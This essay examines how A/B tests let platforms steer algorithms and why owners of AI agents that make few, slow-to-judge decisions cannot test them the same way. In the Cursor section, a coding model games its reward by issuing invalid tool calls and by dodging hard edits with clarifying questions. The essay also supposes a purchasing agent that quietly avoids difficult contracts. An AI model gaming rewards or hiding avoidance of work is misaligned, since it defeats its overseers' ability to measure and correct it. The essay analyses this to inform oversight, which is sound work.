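# A/B testing and the control of AI agents whose decisions are rare and slow to judge

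## How platforms steer their algorithms with A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. Search engines, online shops and social networks use these tests to decide how their algorithms should order results, products and posts. A/B tests are also called online controlled experiments or split tests. Medical researchers ran the same kind of randomised experiment long before the web existed.

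An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the world. Some agents answer customers' questions all day, while others might negotiate a contract, migrate a database or set a department's budget. An agent's owner is the firm or person on whose behalf it acts, and who can change, restrict or replace it. The owner has to find out whether the agent does its work well and correct it where it does not. Platforms have faced the same problem with their algorithms for more than twenty years, and they rely mainly on A/B tests to solve it. These tests work because a ranking algorithm makes millions of small, similar decisions whose effects show up within days. An agent that signs four contracts a year makes only a few large decisions, and their results come in late.

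### One change to a ranking algorithm

Suppose a social network's engineers want to change the order of posts in each user's feed. The current algorithm, version A, favours posts that attract many clicks. Version B would give more weight to posts from close friends. Users might return more often under B, or they might get bored. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its model case is similar, with a platform that has to judge a change to its ranking algorithm on seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

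To begin a test, the platform's software feeds each user's ID into a hash function, a formula whose output looks random, and uses the output to send half the users to A and half to B. The unit of the test is whatever is randomly assigned, which here is the user, though some tests assign single sessions or pages. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on such experiments, say that a user must get the same version on every visit and that knowing one user's version must not help predict another's.

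If the social network offered version B to anyone who wanted it instead of assigning users at random, keen users would take it up first and B would look better than it is. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give a similar example from Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often, because heavy users run into more errors and are also less likely to leave.

Next the platform logs what everyone does and computes a metric, a number for each user that it can average over the group. Suppose the metric is the number of days on which a user opened the app during a two-week test, with a million users in each group. Group A averages 4.20 days and group B 4.22. The standard deviation across users is perhaps four days, so the two averages would differ slightly even if A and B were identical. The typical size of that difference is √(2 × 4² / 1,000,000), or about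 0.006 days. The observed gap of 0.02 is about three and a half times as large. If the two versions were really equal, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about four times in ten thousand. Analysts call this probability the p-value, and by custom they treat a difference as real when the p-value is below 0.05.

Large platforms grow by accumulating small gains. Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the usual improvement to a key metric at between 0.1% and 2%.

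The team then decides whether to ship the new version. *Beyond Winning*, a September 2025 post by Spotify's engineers, sets out typical rules. A team ships the new version if at least one success metric improves and none gets worse, and it aborts if metrics worsen. If no metric changes, and the test was large enough to detect an effect of the size the team hoped for, the team can rework the idea, abandon it, or ship it anyway if the change only concerned infrastructure. When the new version wins, all users get it, and the next idea is tested against it.

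Nobody in this loop checks whether a particular post belonged at the top of a particular feed. The owner judges a version by the average result of its decisions and does not need to examine them individually.

### The number that decides a launch

Platforms choose a metric to decide launches, such as the number of days on which a user opened the app, and call it the overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. Kohavi, Tang and Xu define it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective and set two requirements that are in tension. A test must be able to measure it within a week or two, and the platform must have reason to believe that raising it causes progress towards goals years away.

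Short-term profit is a poor measure of a change's long-term value, since a company can lift its profit this month by raising prices and lose customers next year. Similarly, a search engine could earn more revenue for a while by covering the page with ads. Microsoft's Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of how well it serves users, such as sessions per user. Companies also set guardrails, which are metrics such as the crash rate that a change must not worsen, even if it improves others.

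Owners steer a platform's algorithm through the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the measure by which they judge A/B tests. Bing's relevance team consists of several hundred people whose task is to raise its OEC by 2% a year. They test thousands of changes, and because some look good by luck, the team counts a gain only after it has repeated the test with the finished version. If the OEC is a poor measure of what the owner wants, a team like this will efficiently improve the wrong thing.

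### How many tests, and how often the idea works

Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 and Microsoft about 100,000. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. A social network can sometimes finish one in under a week, while a travel site has to wait longer because people book trips rarely. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bing had more than 200 experiments under way on any given day, each with millions of users. Even Spotify, with 696 million users, runs short of users for its tests. In one year 58 of its teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile app's home screen, and its engineers describe a constant struggle to test more ideas with more precision.

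Most ideas that platforms test do not improve the metric they target. At Microsoft, about a third did. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give a rate of 10–20% for Bing and Google, where years of tuning have used up the easy gains. In slides for a talk, Kohavi (2022) listed 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. At Spotify, about 12% of tests produce a win in the two divisions that run most of them, but the company counts some 64% as informative because a test that catches a harmful change is also useful.

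These rates are rough. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, point out that companies count in different ways and that nobody knows the true rates. They also show that a low success rate casts doubt on the wins themselves. Suppose 1,000 ideas go to test and 100 of them really work. A well-sized test catches about 80% of real improvements, so 80 of the good ideas pass. A useless idea passes by luck 2.5% of the time under the usual threshold, which adds 22 or 23 of the 900 duds. More than a fifth of the declared wins are therefore false. In general, if π is the share of ideas that do not work, the false share of wins is

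0.025π / (0.025π + 0.8(1 − π)),

which comes to about 6% at Microsoft's success rate of one third and 22% at a success rate of one tenth.

Smaller websites may do better. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) is a benchmark built from 318 past website tests in seven industries. The new version won 137 of them, the original won 113, and 68 were inconclusive. The compilers chose which tests to include, so the 43% win rate is not any company's success rate. Even in this selection, the people who proposed the change were wrong, or could not show they were right, more than half the time.

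A/B tests matter for control because owners are bad at guessing which changes will help. In 2012 an employee at Bing suggested a longer headline for advertisements. The idea sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, suspiciously high revenue triggered an automatic alert. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. At Amazon, a senior vice-president forbade further work on recommendations in the shopping cart, on the grounds that they would distract people from paying. An engineer then ran a test, which showed that leaving them out was costing the company real money. Owners overrate changes just as often. Bing spent two years and more than $25 million on adding results from Facebook and Twitter before it accepted that the key metrics had not moved.

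This evidence is slanted. Most of it comes from people who build experimentation platforms, and Spotify also offers one to other firms. It also concerns small changes to products already refined through thousands of tests. A purchasing manager choosing between a reliable supplier and a shaky one may well guess right more often than a designer choosing among 41 shades of blue for a results page, a test Google ran.

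Decision-makers at a platform still have the final say over what launches. Participants in a workshop assembled by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that a measured effect is one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. They also thought it proper for decision-makers to adjust an estimate when they know that the new experiment differs from past ones. Bing's advertising team has knowingly shipped monthly packages of changes that lowered revenue, because of legal requirements or limits on space. But platform decision-makers have measurements to inform their judgement, which someone responsible for a one-off decision does not.

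### What an A/B test needs

Kohavi, Tang and Xu list four ingredients of a useful experiment: units that do not affect one another, enough of them, a metric that people have agreed on and can measure, and changes that are easy to make. Comparing these experiments with the control of AI agents is easier if the requirements are rearranged slightly and a fifth is added, one that can usually be assumed in a two-week test on a website.

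1. There are many comparable units. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend thousands, and the smaller the difference an owner wants to find, the more it takes. The units must also be alike enough to average. One user's active days and another's add up to something meaningful, whereas a database migration and a budget do not.

2. Outcomes arrive quickly. Either the result itself comes in during the test, or the owner has a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a result too late to wait for. Platforms care most about effects they see only after quarters or years, so nearly all of them lean on surrogates, and how well these predict is a large subject of its own.

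3. The outcome traces back to the change. Random assignment spreads every other cause (the weather, a football final, a rival's advertising campaign) evenly over both groups, so the difference that remains comes from the version. This fails when treating one unit affects another. It also fails when there is only one unit. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's example is a merger, since a company cannot both merge and not merge and then compare.

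4. Mistakes are cheap. A bad version B gives half the users a slightly worse feed for a fortnight, and the platform can switch them all back to A at once. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues even recommend running some tests that make the product worse for a time, for the sake of what the company learns, and Bing has deliberately degraded its search results for that purpose. Nobody would do this with flight-control software, where a change needs the approval of the aviation regulator before it goes near a passenger.

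5. The version stays in use long enough for the owner to judge it. In long experiments this already causes trouble on platforms. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams keep refining the new version while the test runs, so the result describes a sequence of versions, and that an algorithm which learns from fresh data changes even when nobody touches it.

### Choosing a supplier for a year

Now suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent choose its packaging supplier for the coming year. The agent reads the bids, checks references, negotiates a price and signs. Set beside the change to the news feed, the decision looks like this:

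| Condition | New ranking of a feed | Supplier for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable units | Two million users, who open the feed many times each | One contract, perhaps with a few loosely similar ones elsewhere in the firm |
| Time to the outcome | Two weeks | A year, or longer if defects surface late |
| Tracing the outcome | Chance evens out all other causes | Fuel prices, demand and warehouse staffing all affect deliveries, and nobody sees how the losing bidder would have done |
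| Cost of a mistake | A slightly worse feed, which the platform can undo at once | Months of late or faulty deliveries, and a penalty for leaving early |
| Version in use | B stays the same until the test ends | The developer may release a new model, and the owner switch to it, before the year is out |

(The developer is the company that trains the model on which the agent runs, and it is often a different firm from the owner.)

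Two kinds of decision are made on a platform. The algorithm decides which post each user sees first, millions of times a day, and the owner decides once whether to launch that version of the algorithm. The agent's choice of supplier corresponds to the placing of a single post, and the manufacturer's choice of which agent should do the purchasing, on which model and with which instructions, corresponds to the owner's launch decision. The owner can decide whether to launch by adding up the results of the small decisions, but the manufacturer has only one purchasing decision to judge the agent by. That decision also matters by itself, as the position of one post hardly ever does, so the manufacturer would want to know whether it was right even if it never planned to use the agent again.

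Many AI agents make decisions that are neither rare nor slow to judge. An agent that handles ten thousand refund requests a week easily meets the first condition and probably most of the others, so its owner can test two versions of its instructions much as a platform tests two rankings. Sigerson and colleagues say that chatbots may present the same problem as search engines and recommenders, with changes to the model or its standing instructions instead of to a ranking. Testing becomes harder when decisions are few, differ from one another and take a long time to show results.

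If platform owners steer their algorithms mainly by experiment, and experiments need the five conditions, then their success is evidence about refund agents but not much evidence about purchasing agents. That weakens the argument that, because platform owners can steer algorithms that make far more decisions than any staff could review, the owner of an agent should be able to steer it too, whatever it does. An optimist could reasonably reply that firms have always employed purchasing managers whose decisions no one could A/B test, and have kept control of them by other means, such as references, spending limits, audits and dismissal. The platforms' experience cannot show whether those means would also work for agents.

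A loss of control at this level need not be dramatic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader loss of this kind, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. It argues that people keep these systems roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and so does the feedback that used to correct institutions. Kulveit and colleagues include the choice of suppliers among the decisions that may pass to AI, and they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that do not. This can continue even while each AI system successfully follows its own instructions. Their argument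 does not depend on experiments, but they mention A/B testing as a technique that has made online content more addictive. In that example, a platform's owner can have firm control of an algorithm while its users have little say. The paper is concerned with feedback from citizens, workers and consumers to institutions, whereas an A/B test gives an owner feedback from users. Owners losing the feedback they get from A/B tests would be an additional mechanism, inside the firm, and would need its own evidence.

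Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that reinforces the risk and none that holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The objection has some force inside a firm, where an owner who notices that nobody can test the agent's supplier choices may sign shorter contracts, split the order between two suppliers, or give the decision back to a person. Each of these measures costs money, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, rivals who skip them will put the owner under pressure.

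## How many decisions a test needs

A test needs more than one decision, so it can't help with the manufacturer's choice of supplier. But another owner's agent might make fifty large decisions a year on contracts, database migrations, budgets and the like. That owner could give half of them to version A of the agent and half to version B. How large would the difference between the versions have to be for the owner to detect it?

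### The sample size rule

Analysts estimate how many decisions a test needs with a rule of thumb that follows from the arithmetic of the news-feed test. Let σ be the standard deviation of the metric across units, n the number of units in each group, or arm, and δ the true difference between the versions. By chance alone, the two averages will typically differ by about √(2σ²/n). This is the standard error, which was 0.006 days for the news feed. Under the 5% convention, the analyst announces a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

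Suppose the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Luck then pushes the observed gap above the line in half of all tests and below it in the other half, so the analyst misses a real difference half the time. To clear the line in 80% of tests, the usual target, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16σ²/δ² per arm.

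The exact multiplier is 15.7. Najmi derives the same rule in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, a post about experiments at Google, but for a 90% chance of detection, which raises the multiplier to 21. Solving the rule for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually find, which is δ ≈ 4σ/√n. Finding a difference half as large takes four times as many units.

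For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ² is p(1 − p). If 5% of a platform's users click on a recommendation and the team hopes to raise that by a twentieth, to 5.25%, then σ² is 0.0475, δ is 0.0025, and the rule gives about 122,000 users per arm. A large platform can recruit that many in a day. Najmi notes that a mature service often cares about changes of around 1%, and raising this click rate by 1%, to 5.05%, would require about three million users per arm.

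### Fifty decisions a year

Suppose that 70% of the agent's decisions turn out well and somebody can reliably tell which ones. The variance σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With 25 decisions in each arm, the minimum detectable effect is 4 × √0.21 / √25, or about 37 percentage points.

An agent that is right 70% of the time can improve by at most 30 points, not 37. But the rule slightly overstates the smallest detectable difference when accuracy is near 100%, because an agent that never errs has no variance. An exact test would detect a flawless version B about four times in five. So a year of testing can distinguish the current agent from a perfect one, or from one that gets only a third of its decisions right, but it will usually miss smaller differences.

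A five-point improvement, from 70% to 75%, would please most owners. Finding it takes 16 × 0.21 / 0.05² = 1,344 decisions per arm, about 2,700 in all, which is 54 years of work for this agent. The same calculation for busier agents looks much better:

| Decisions a year | Smallest gap a one-year test will usually find | Time to find a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 points | 54 years |
| 500 | 12 points | 5.4 years |
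| 5,000 | 3.7 points | 6½ months |
| 520,000 (the refund agent, at 10,000 a week) | 0.4 points | 2 days |

Each of the fifty decisions is more informative than a click. Najmi explains that platforms with billions of records can still struggle to measure anything because the events they care about are rare, so most records are zeros. His measure of this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 4.4 for an event that happens 5% of the time and 0.65 for one that happens 70% of the time. The number of units needed to detect a given percentage change grows with the square of this coefficient, so the platform needs about 44 times as many clicks as the owner needs decisions, though the owner still runs out of data first.

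Many customer-service agents fall in the middle rows of the table. Cresta, a company that sells AI agents for customer conversations, has published estimates of how long tests would take for three clients. It estimated under a week for a lender with 4,400 conversations a week, and about three weeks for a home security firm with 1,800 calls a week. The third client, a brand with 180 conversations a week, wanted to know whether bullet-point answers resolve more issues than prose answers. Only half of its conversations were relevant to the question. Cresta estimated that the test would need about 2,200 conversations, or roughly twelve weeks.

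Even Cresta's figure looks optimistic. It gives about 550 relevant conversations per arm, enough by the rule to detect a five-point gain only if the agent already resolves about 90% of issues. If the agent resolves half of them, the test would take about 36 weeks. Cresta warns that the agent, the customers and the business question may all change within twelve weeks, and it recommends reading transcripts and running simulations when there are few conversations.

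### When a few outcomes dwarf the rest

Counting decisions as good or bad ignores how much their outcomes differ in size. Most contracts save or lose a little, but occasionally one loses a great deal. When outcomes are this skewed, their average takes many decisions to stabilize. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) suggests at least 355 × s² units per arm before relying on the usual significance thresholds, where s is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the outcomes are. Revenue per user at Bing had a skewness of 17.9, so it needed about 114,000 users per arm.

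They recommend capping extreme values. Capping each user's value at $10 a week cut the skewness to 5.2 and the requirement to 9,700 users. The requirement doesn't apply when the two arms are equally large, because the skew largely cancels out in the difference, leaving only the 16σ²/δ² rule. An agent's owner can rarely use a cap, because the extreme cases are often the ones that matter most.

Suppose an agent handles 50 contracts a year. It saves €10,000 on each contract, except that on average one in 50 loses €500,000 because the agent overlooks a liability clause. Its average result is a loss of €10,000 a year, but in 36% of years it makes no such mistake and appears to have saved €500,000. If the owner tested two identical copies of this agent on 25 contracts each, in nearly half of all years exactly one copy would make the mistake at least once, and the other would look far better by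 chance. Distinguishing this agent from one that makes the mistake half as often would take about 2,400 contracts per arm, or 95 years.

### Ruling out rare failures

For some failures, the owner cares more about whether the rate is tolerable than about which version is better. An agent that wipes a production database once in a thousand migrations may be too dangerous to use, even if the other 999 go well.

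The simplest evidence is a clean record, meaning a run of decisions without a failure. If the agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean decisions the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Fifty clean decisions rule out only rates above roughly 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean decisions, which would take this agent 60 years.

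The 3,000 decisions must also include no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the owner then needs about 4,700 decisions to reach the same conclusion. An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows, once in 2,000 decisions, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, so the owner would usually end up rejecting or retesting an acceptable agent.

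Comparing two versions on rare failures is harder still. To tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000, the sample size rule gives 16 × 0.0015 / 0.001² = 24,000 decisions per arm, or 48,000 in total. That would take 960 years at fifty decisions a year, while the refund agent would make that many in five weeks.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Safety engineers ran into this limit long before there were AI agents. Regulators wanted the critical computers in airliners to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if software has run for t hours without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about its failure rate should give it an even chance of failing within the next t hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without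 failure, the observer would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to separate decisions. If the first fifty decisions were all good, an owner who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next fifty will all be good at 51/101, again about even.

An owner may already have an opinion of the agent, perhaps because it did well on earlier work. Littlewood and Strigini allow for such prior beliefs. They find that an observer who will test for only a thousand hours, and wants to end up believing in a million hours between failures, has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. The test adds almost nothing, so the confidence has to come from another source.

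They also consider where it might come from. Mechanical engineers can overload a part on purpose and infer how it will behave under ordinary loads, but software fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events, so there is no load to increase. Experience with similar products helps only if the new product really is similar, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Repairs are also a problem because a bad fix may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time. Changing an agent's model or rewriting its instructions has much the same effect as a repair. An owner who switches models every year never gets more than fifty decisions from one version.

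In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is the bare minimum of evidence.

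To get round this, Littlewood and Strigini considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together in an hour is about one in a hundred million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, it could be as high as one in a hundred. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem did. In experiments, separately written versions were more reliable together than alone, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because the same inputs are hard for everyone. An owner who asks three agents to vote on a contract should expect a similarly limited gain, especially if all three run on the same model.

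Modest goals don't have this problem. An owner who can accept one failure in twenty needs only about sixty decisions with no failures, a little over a year's worth.

Driverless cars brought the argument to a wider public. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to travel to demonstrate a rate that low. They would need 275 million miles without a death to do so with 95% confidence, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of decisions. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that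 test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles. Ten years later, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has presumably passed the lower figure of 275 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the last three months. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies in that distance. Waymo's miles were also all on city streets, while the national death rate includes motorways. Clubic notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

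Differences in more frequent events can be detected much sooner. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be chance. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study covered only four cities, and that in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

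Critics of the RAND report have attacked its assumption of a hundred-car fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant asked why the fleet should be so small. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good objection, and Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars supports it. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025), co-author of the 1993 paper, defended the calculation and said it assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles add up.

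Owners of agents could in principle pool the decisions of many copies, as car fleets do, if the decisions are alike enough to count together. But an agent's decisions, such as a database migration and a budget, can differ more than two stretches of road do. Some researchers try to forecast rare failures from tests in which no failure has yet occurred.

### Choosing a version without being sure

An owner may well reply that statistical significance is irrelevant because the owner will have to use one version or the other next year anyway. On this view, if B did better than A in a small test, B is the better bet, however weak the evidence, and waiting 54 years for certainty would be absurd.

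Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, turned this into a method for marketing. A firm with N customers shows version A to n of them and version B to another n, then gives the rest whichever version did better. A larger test makes a wrong choice less likely, but it exposes more customers to the worse version and leaves fewer to benefit from the choice. A false alarm does no harm if switching is free, because the two versions are equally good.

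The best size for the test depends on how much versions usually differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true averages of different versions, and σ, as before, the standard deviation of single outcomes. Feit and Berman show that the most profitable test has

n = √( (N/4)(σ/τ)² + (¾(σ/τ)²)² ) − ¾(σ/τ)²

customers in each arm. In their main example, a website expects 100,000 visitors, and data from 2,101 earlier website tests suggest that click rates vary around 68% with a τ of 3 points. The formula gives 2,284 visitors per arm, whereas a conventional test for a 2% improvement would want 18,468. The small test picks the worse page 10% of the time, and it still captures 91% of what the firm would gain over a random choice if it knew the better page in advance. The conventional test makes fewer mistakes but yields 476 fewer clicks, since it uses up more than a third of the visitors. In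 another example, about online advertising, the conventional test would need 4.8 million people per arm out of a population of one million.

For an agent with fifty decisions, N is 50 and σ is √0.21, or 0.458. If τ is 5 points, two versions picked at random differ by about 5.6 points on average. Then (σ/τ)² is 84, and the formula gives √(1,050 + 3,969) − 63, or about 8. The owner should try each version on eight decisions and let the winner make the other 34.

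Feit and Berman also give the expected gain over choosing at random. For each remaining decision it is τ² / (√π × √(τ² + σ²/n)), or 0.0083 here. Over 34 decisions the gain is 0.28, so the test gives the owner a little more than one extra good decision every four years. The owner picks the worse version 40% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for versions that differ less or more, and the gain a perfectly informed owner would make.

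| Spread between versions (τ) | Decisions per arm | Chance of picking the worse version | Extra good decisions a year from the test | Extra good decisions a year with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8 | 44% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 points | 8 | 40% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 7 | 33% | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Whether this is worth the trouble depends on the stakes. If a good decision is worth €100,000 more than a bad one, the gain in the middle row is worth €28,000 a year, and a test that is mainly record-keeping may cost less than that. The gain also grows if the chosen version stays in use. Over five years and 250 decisions, the best test has 33 decisions per arm and yields about 2.8 extra good decisions. But it takes 16 months to run, and few owners will want to keep the same two versions of an agent for that long.

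So the reply is sound advice for an owner with fifty decisions: to use the evidence without waiting for statistical significance. It is a weaker defence of the owner's control. Platform owners learn which changes work and build on them, but an owner who is wrong 40% of the time does only slightly better than chance and learns very little about the agent.

The method also needs a value for τ, which Feit and Berman got from thousands of earlier tests. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) used a similar archive at Netflix to argue that if a firm wants to maximise its returns and can test and launch at no cost, it should try many more ideas with fewer users each and relax the 5% threshold. If new ideas are as likely to help as to harm, such a firm should launch any idea that does better in its test, however slightly, which means accepting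 a one-sided p-value of up to 0.5.

The advice changes if new versions are usually a little worse than the current one. Suppose they are one point worse on average, with a standard deviation of five points. By the formula of Sudijono and colleagues, an owner who has tried each version on eight decisions should then switch only if the new one got at least two more right. An owner with no archive has to guess which case applies, and with so few decisions the guess will often determine which version the owner chooses. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that the conclusion of a test of aircraft software depended on what the observer believed beforehand.

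This method also misses most rare disasters. Suppose version A makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 decisions and version B once in 500. If each version makes eight decisions in the test, there is about a 98% chance that neither makes such a mistake. The owner will then choose on ordinary results, and may well pick B because it got a better price on one contract.

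## Pooling decisions across copies of the same agent

An owner with fifty large decisions a year can't run a useful test, but the agent's developer may be able to, because one model can act for thousands of owners. If 5,000 firms each give the same purchasing agent fifty large decisions a year, the agent makes 250,000 decisions a year, or almost 700 a day. The developer could give version A to half of the firms and version B to the rest. If it learns how the decisions turned out, it could detect in about four days the five-point gap that would take a single owner 54 years to detect. If nothing fails, it could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in less than a week. Telling that rate from one twice as high would take about ten weeks.

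If this works, experiments fail only for owners who act alone.

Pooled decisions provide less information than their number suggests, because decisions at one firm resemble each other. The same staff write the instructions, and the same suppliers bid. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per firm and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two decisions at the same firm. With fifty decisions per firm and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so a year's 250,000 decisions contain about as much information as 42,000 independent ones. At fifty decisions a year, a single owner would still need more than 800 years to collect that many.

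### Training a coding agent on its users

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, already steers its agent this way. The agent can run on Composer, a model that Cursor trains itself, so Cursor is the developer, and the programmers and firms who use the editor are the owners.

Much of Composer's training takes place in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks in environments that imitate real sessions, with a reward for code that is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. Cursor trains the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns more reward. Users are harder to simulate than computers, so the model may learn habits that work only in the simulation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how Cursor deals with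 this by also training the model on what its real users do.

Each training cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, that is already serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from their sessions and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It uses these to adjust the model's parameters, then runs the new checkpoint through standard tests. These include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions after finding that scores on public benchmarks often matched real usefulness only loosely. If the new checkpoint shows no serious regressions, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. A short cycle helps because the training works best on data from the same model that it is adjusting. Even then the signal is noisy, and Cursor needs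 large batches to make progress.

Cursor checked the result with A/B tests on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give these figures without sample sizes or margins of error, and they work for the company that sells the agent. Large platforms usually get gains of this size from a successful change, but a single owner could not have detected them. For example, if 80% of edits stay in the code without the change, detecting a 2.28% improvement takes about 7,700 edits in each group.

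Cursor's model, Composer, also learned to game its reward. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format, and some of these calls are invalid. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

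In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could not be penalised for code it never wrote. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never shifted back to favouring edits, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline on their monitoring charts and changed the reward function.

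In both cases the model improved its score by avoiding difficult tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation, because people who want to finish their work are unforgiving, and each attempt at gaming shows the engineers a flaw to fix. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. The reward did not capture that at first, and Cursor caught the second flaw because it could watch the editing rate across many sessions. A purchasing agent that handed its difficult contracts back to the staff would just look cautious to an owner who saw fifty decisions a year.

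Cursor's success is good evidence that a developer can steer an agent by pooling decisions across its copies, at least when, as with Cursor, users react to a suggested edit within an hour and can usually reject an edit they dislike. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and hear from users less often, and are adapting the training to that.

### Seventy thousand job applications

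Randomised trials of agents also work outside software. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, of which 67,056 were eligible.

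The firm randomly assigned each eligible application to one of three conditions. About 60% of applicants spoke to the AI agent, 20% spoke to a human recruiter, and 20% could choose. The agent used the recruiters' own interview guide, which covers up to 14 topics, and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Everyone who completed the interview then took the same test of language and analytical skills. In all three conditions, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test score and decided whether to make an offer.

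| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001. By the sample size rule, a test needs about 12,600 applications in each group to detect a gap like the one in offers, and the smaller group had 13,557. A firm that hires three senior managers a year could never run a test this large for those posts.

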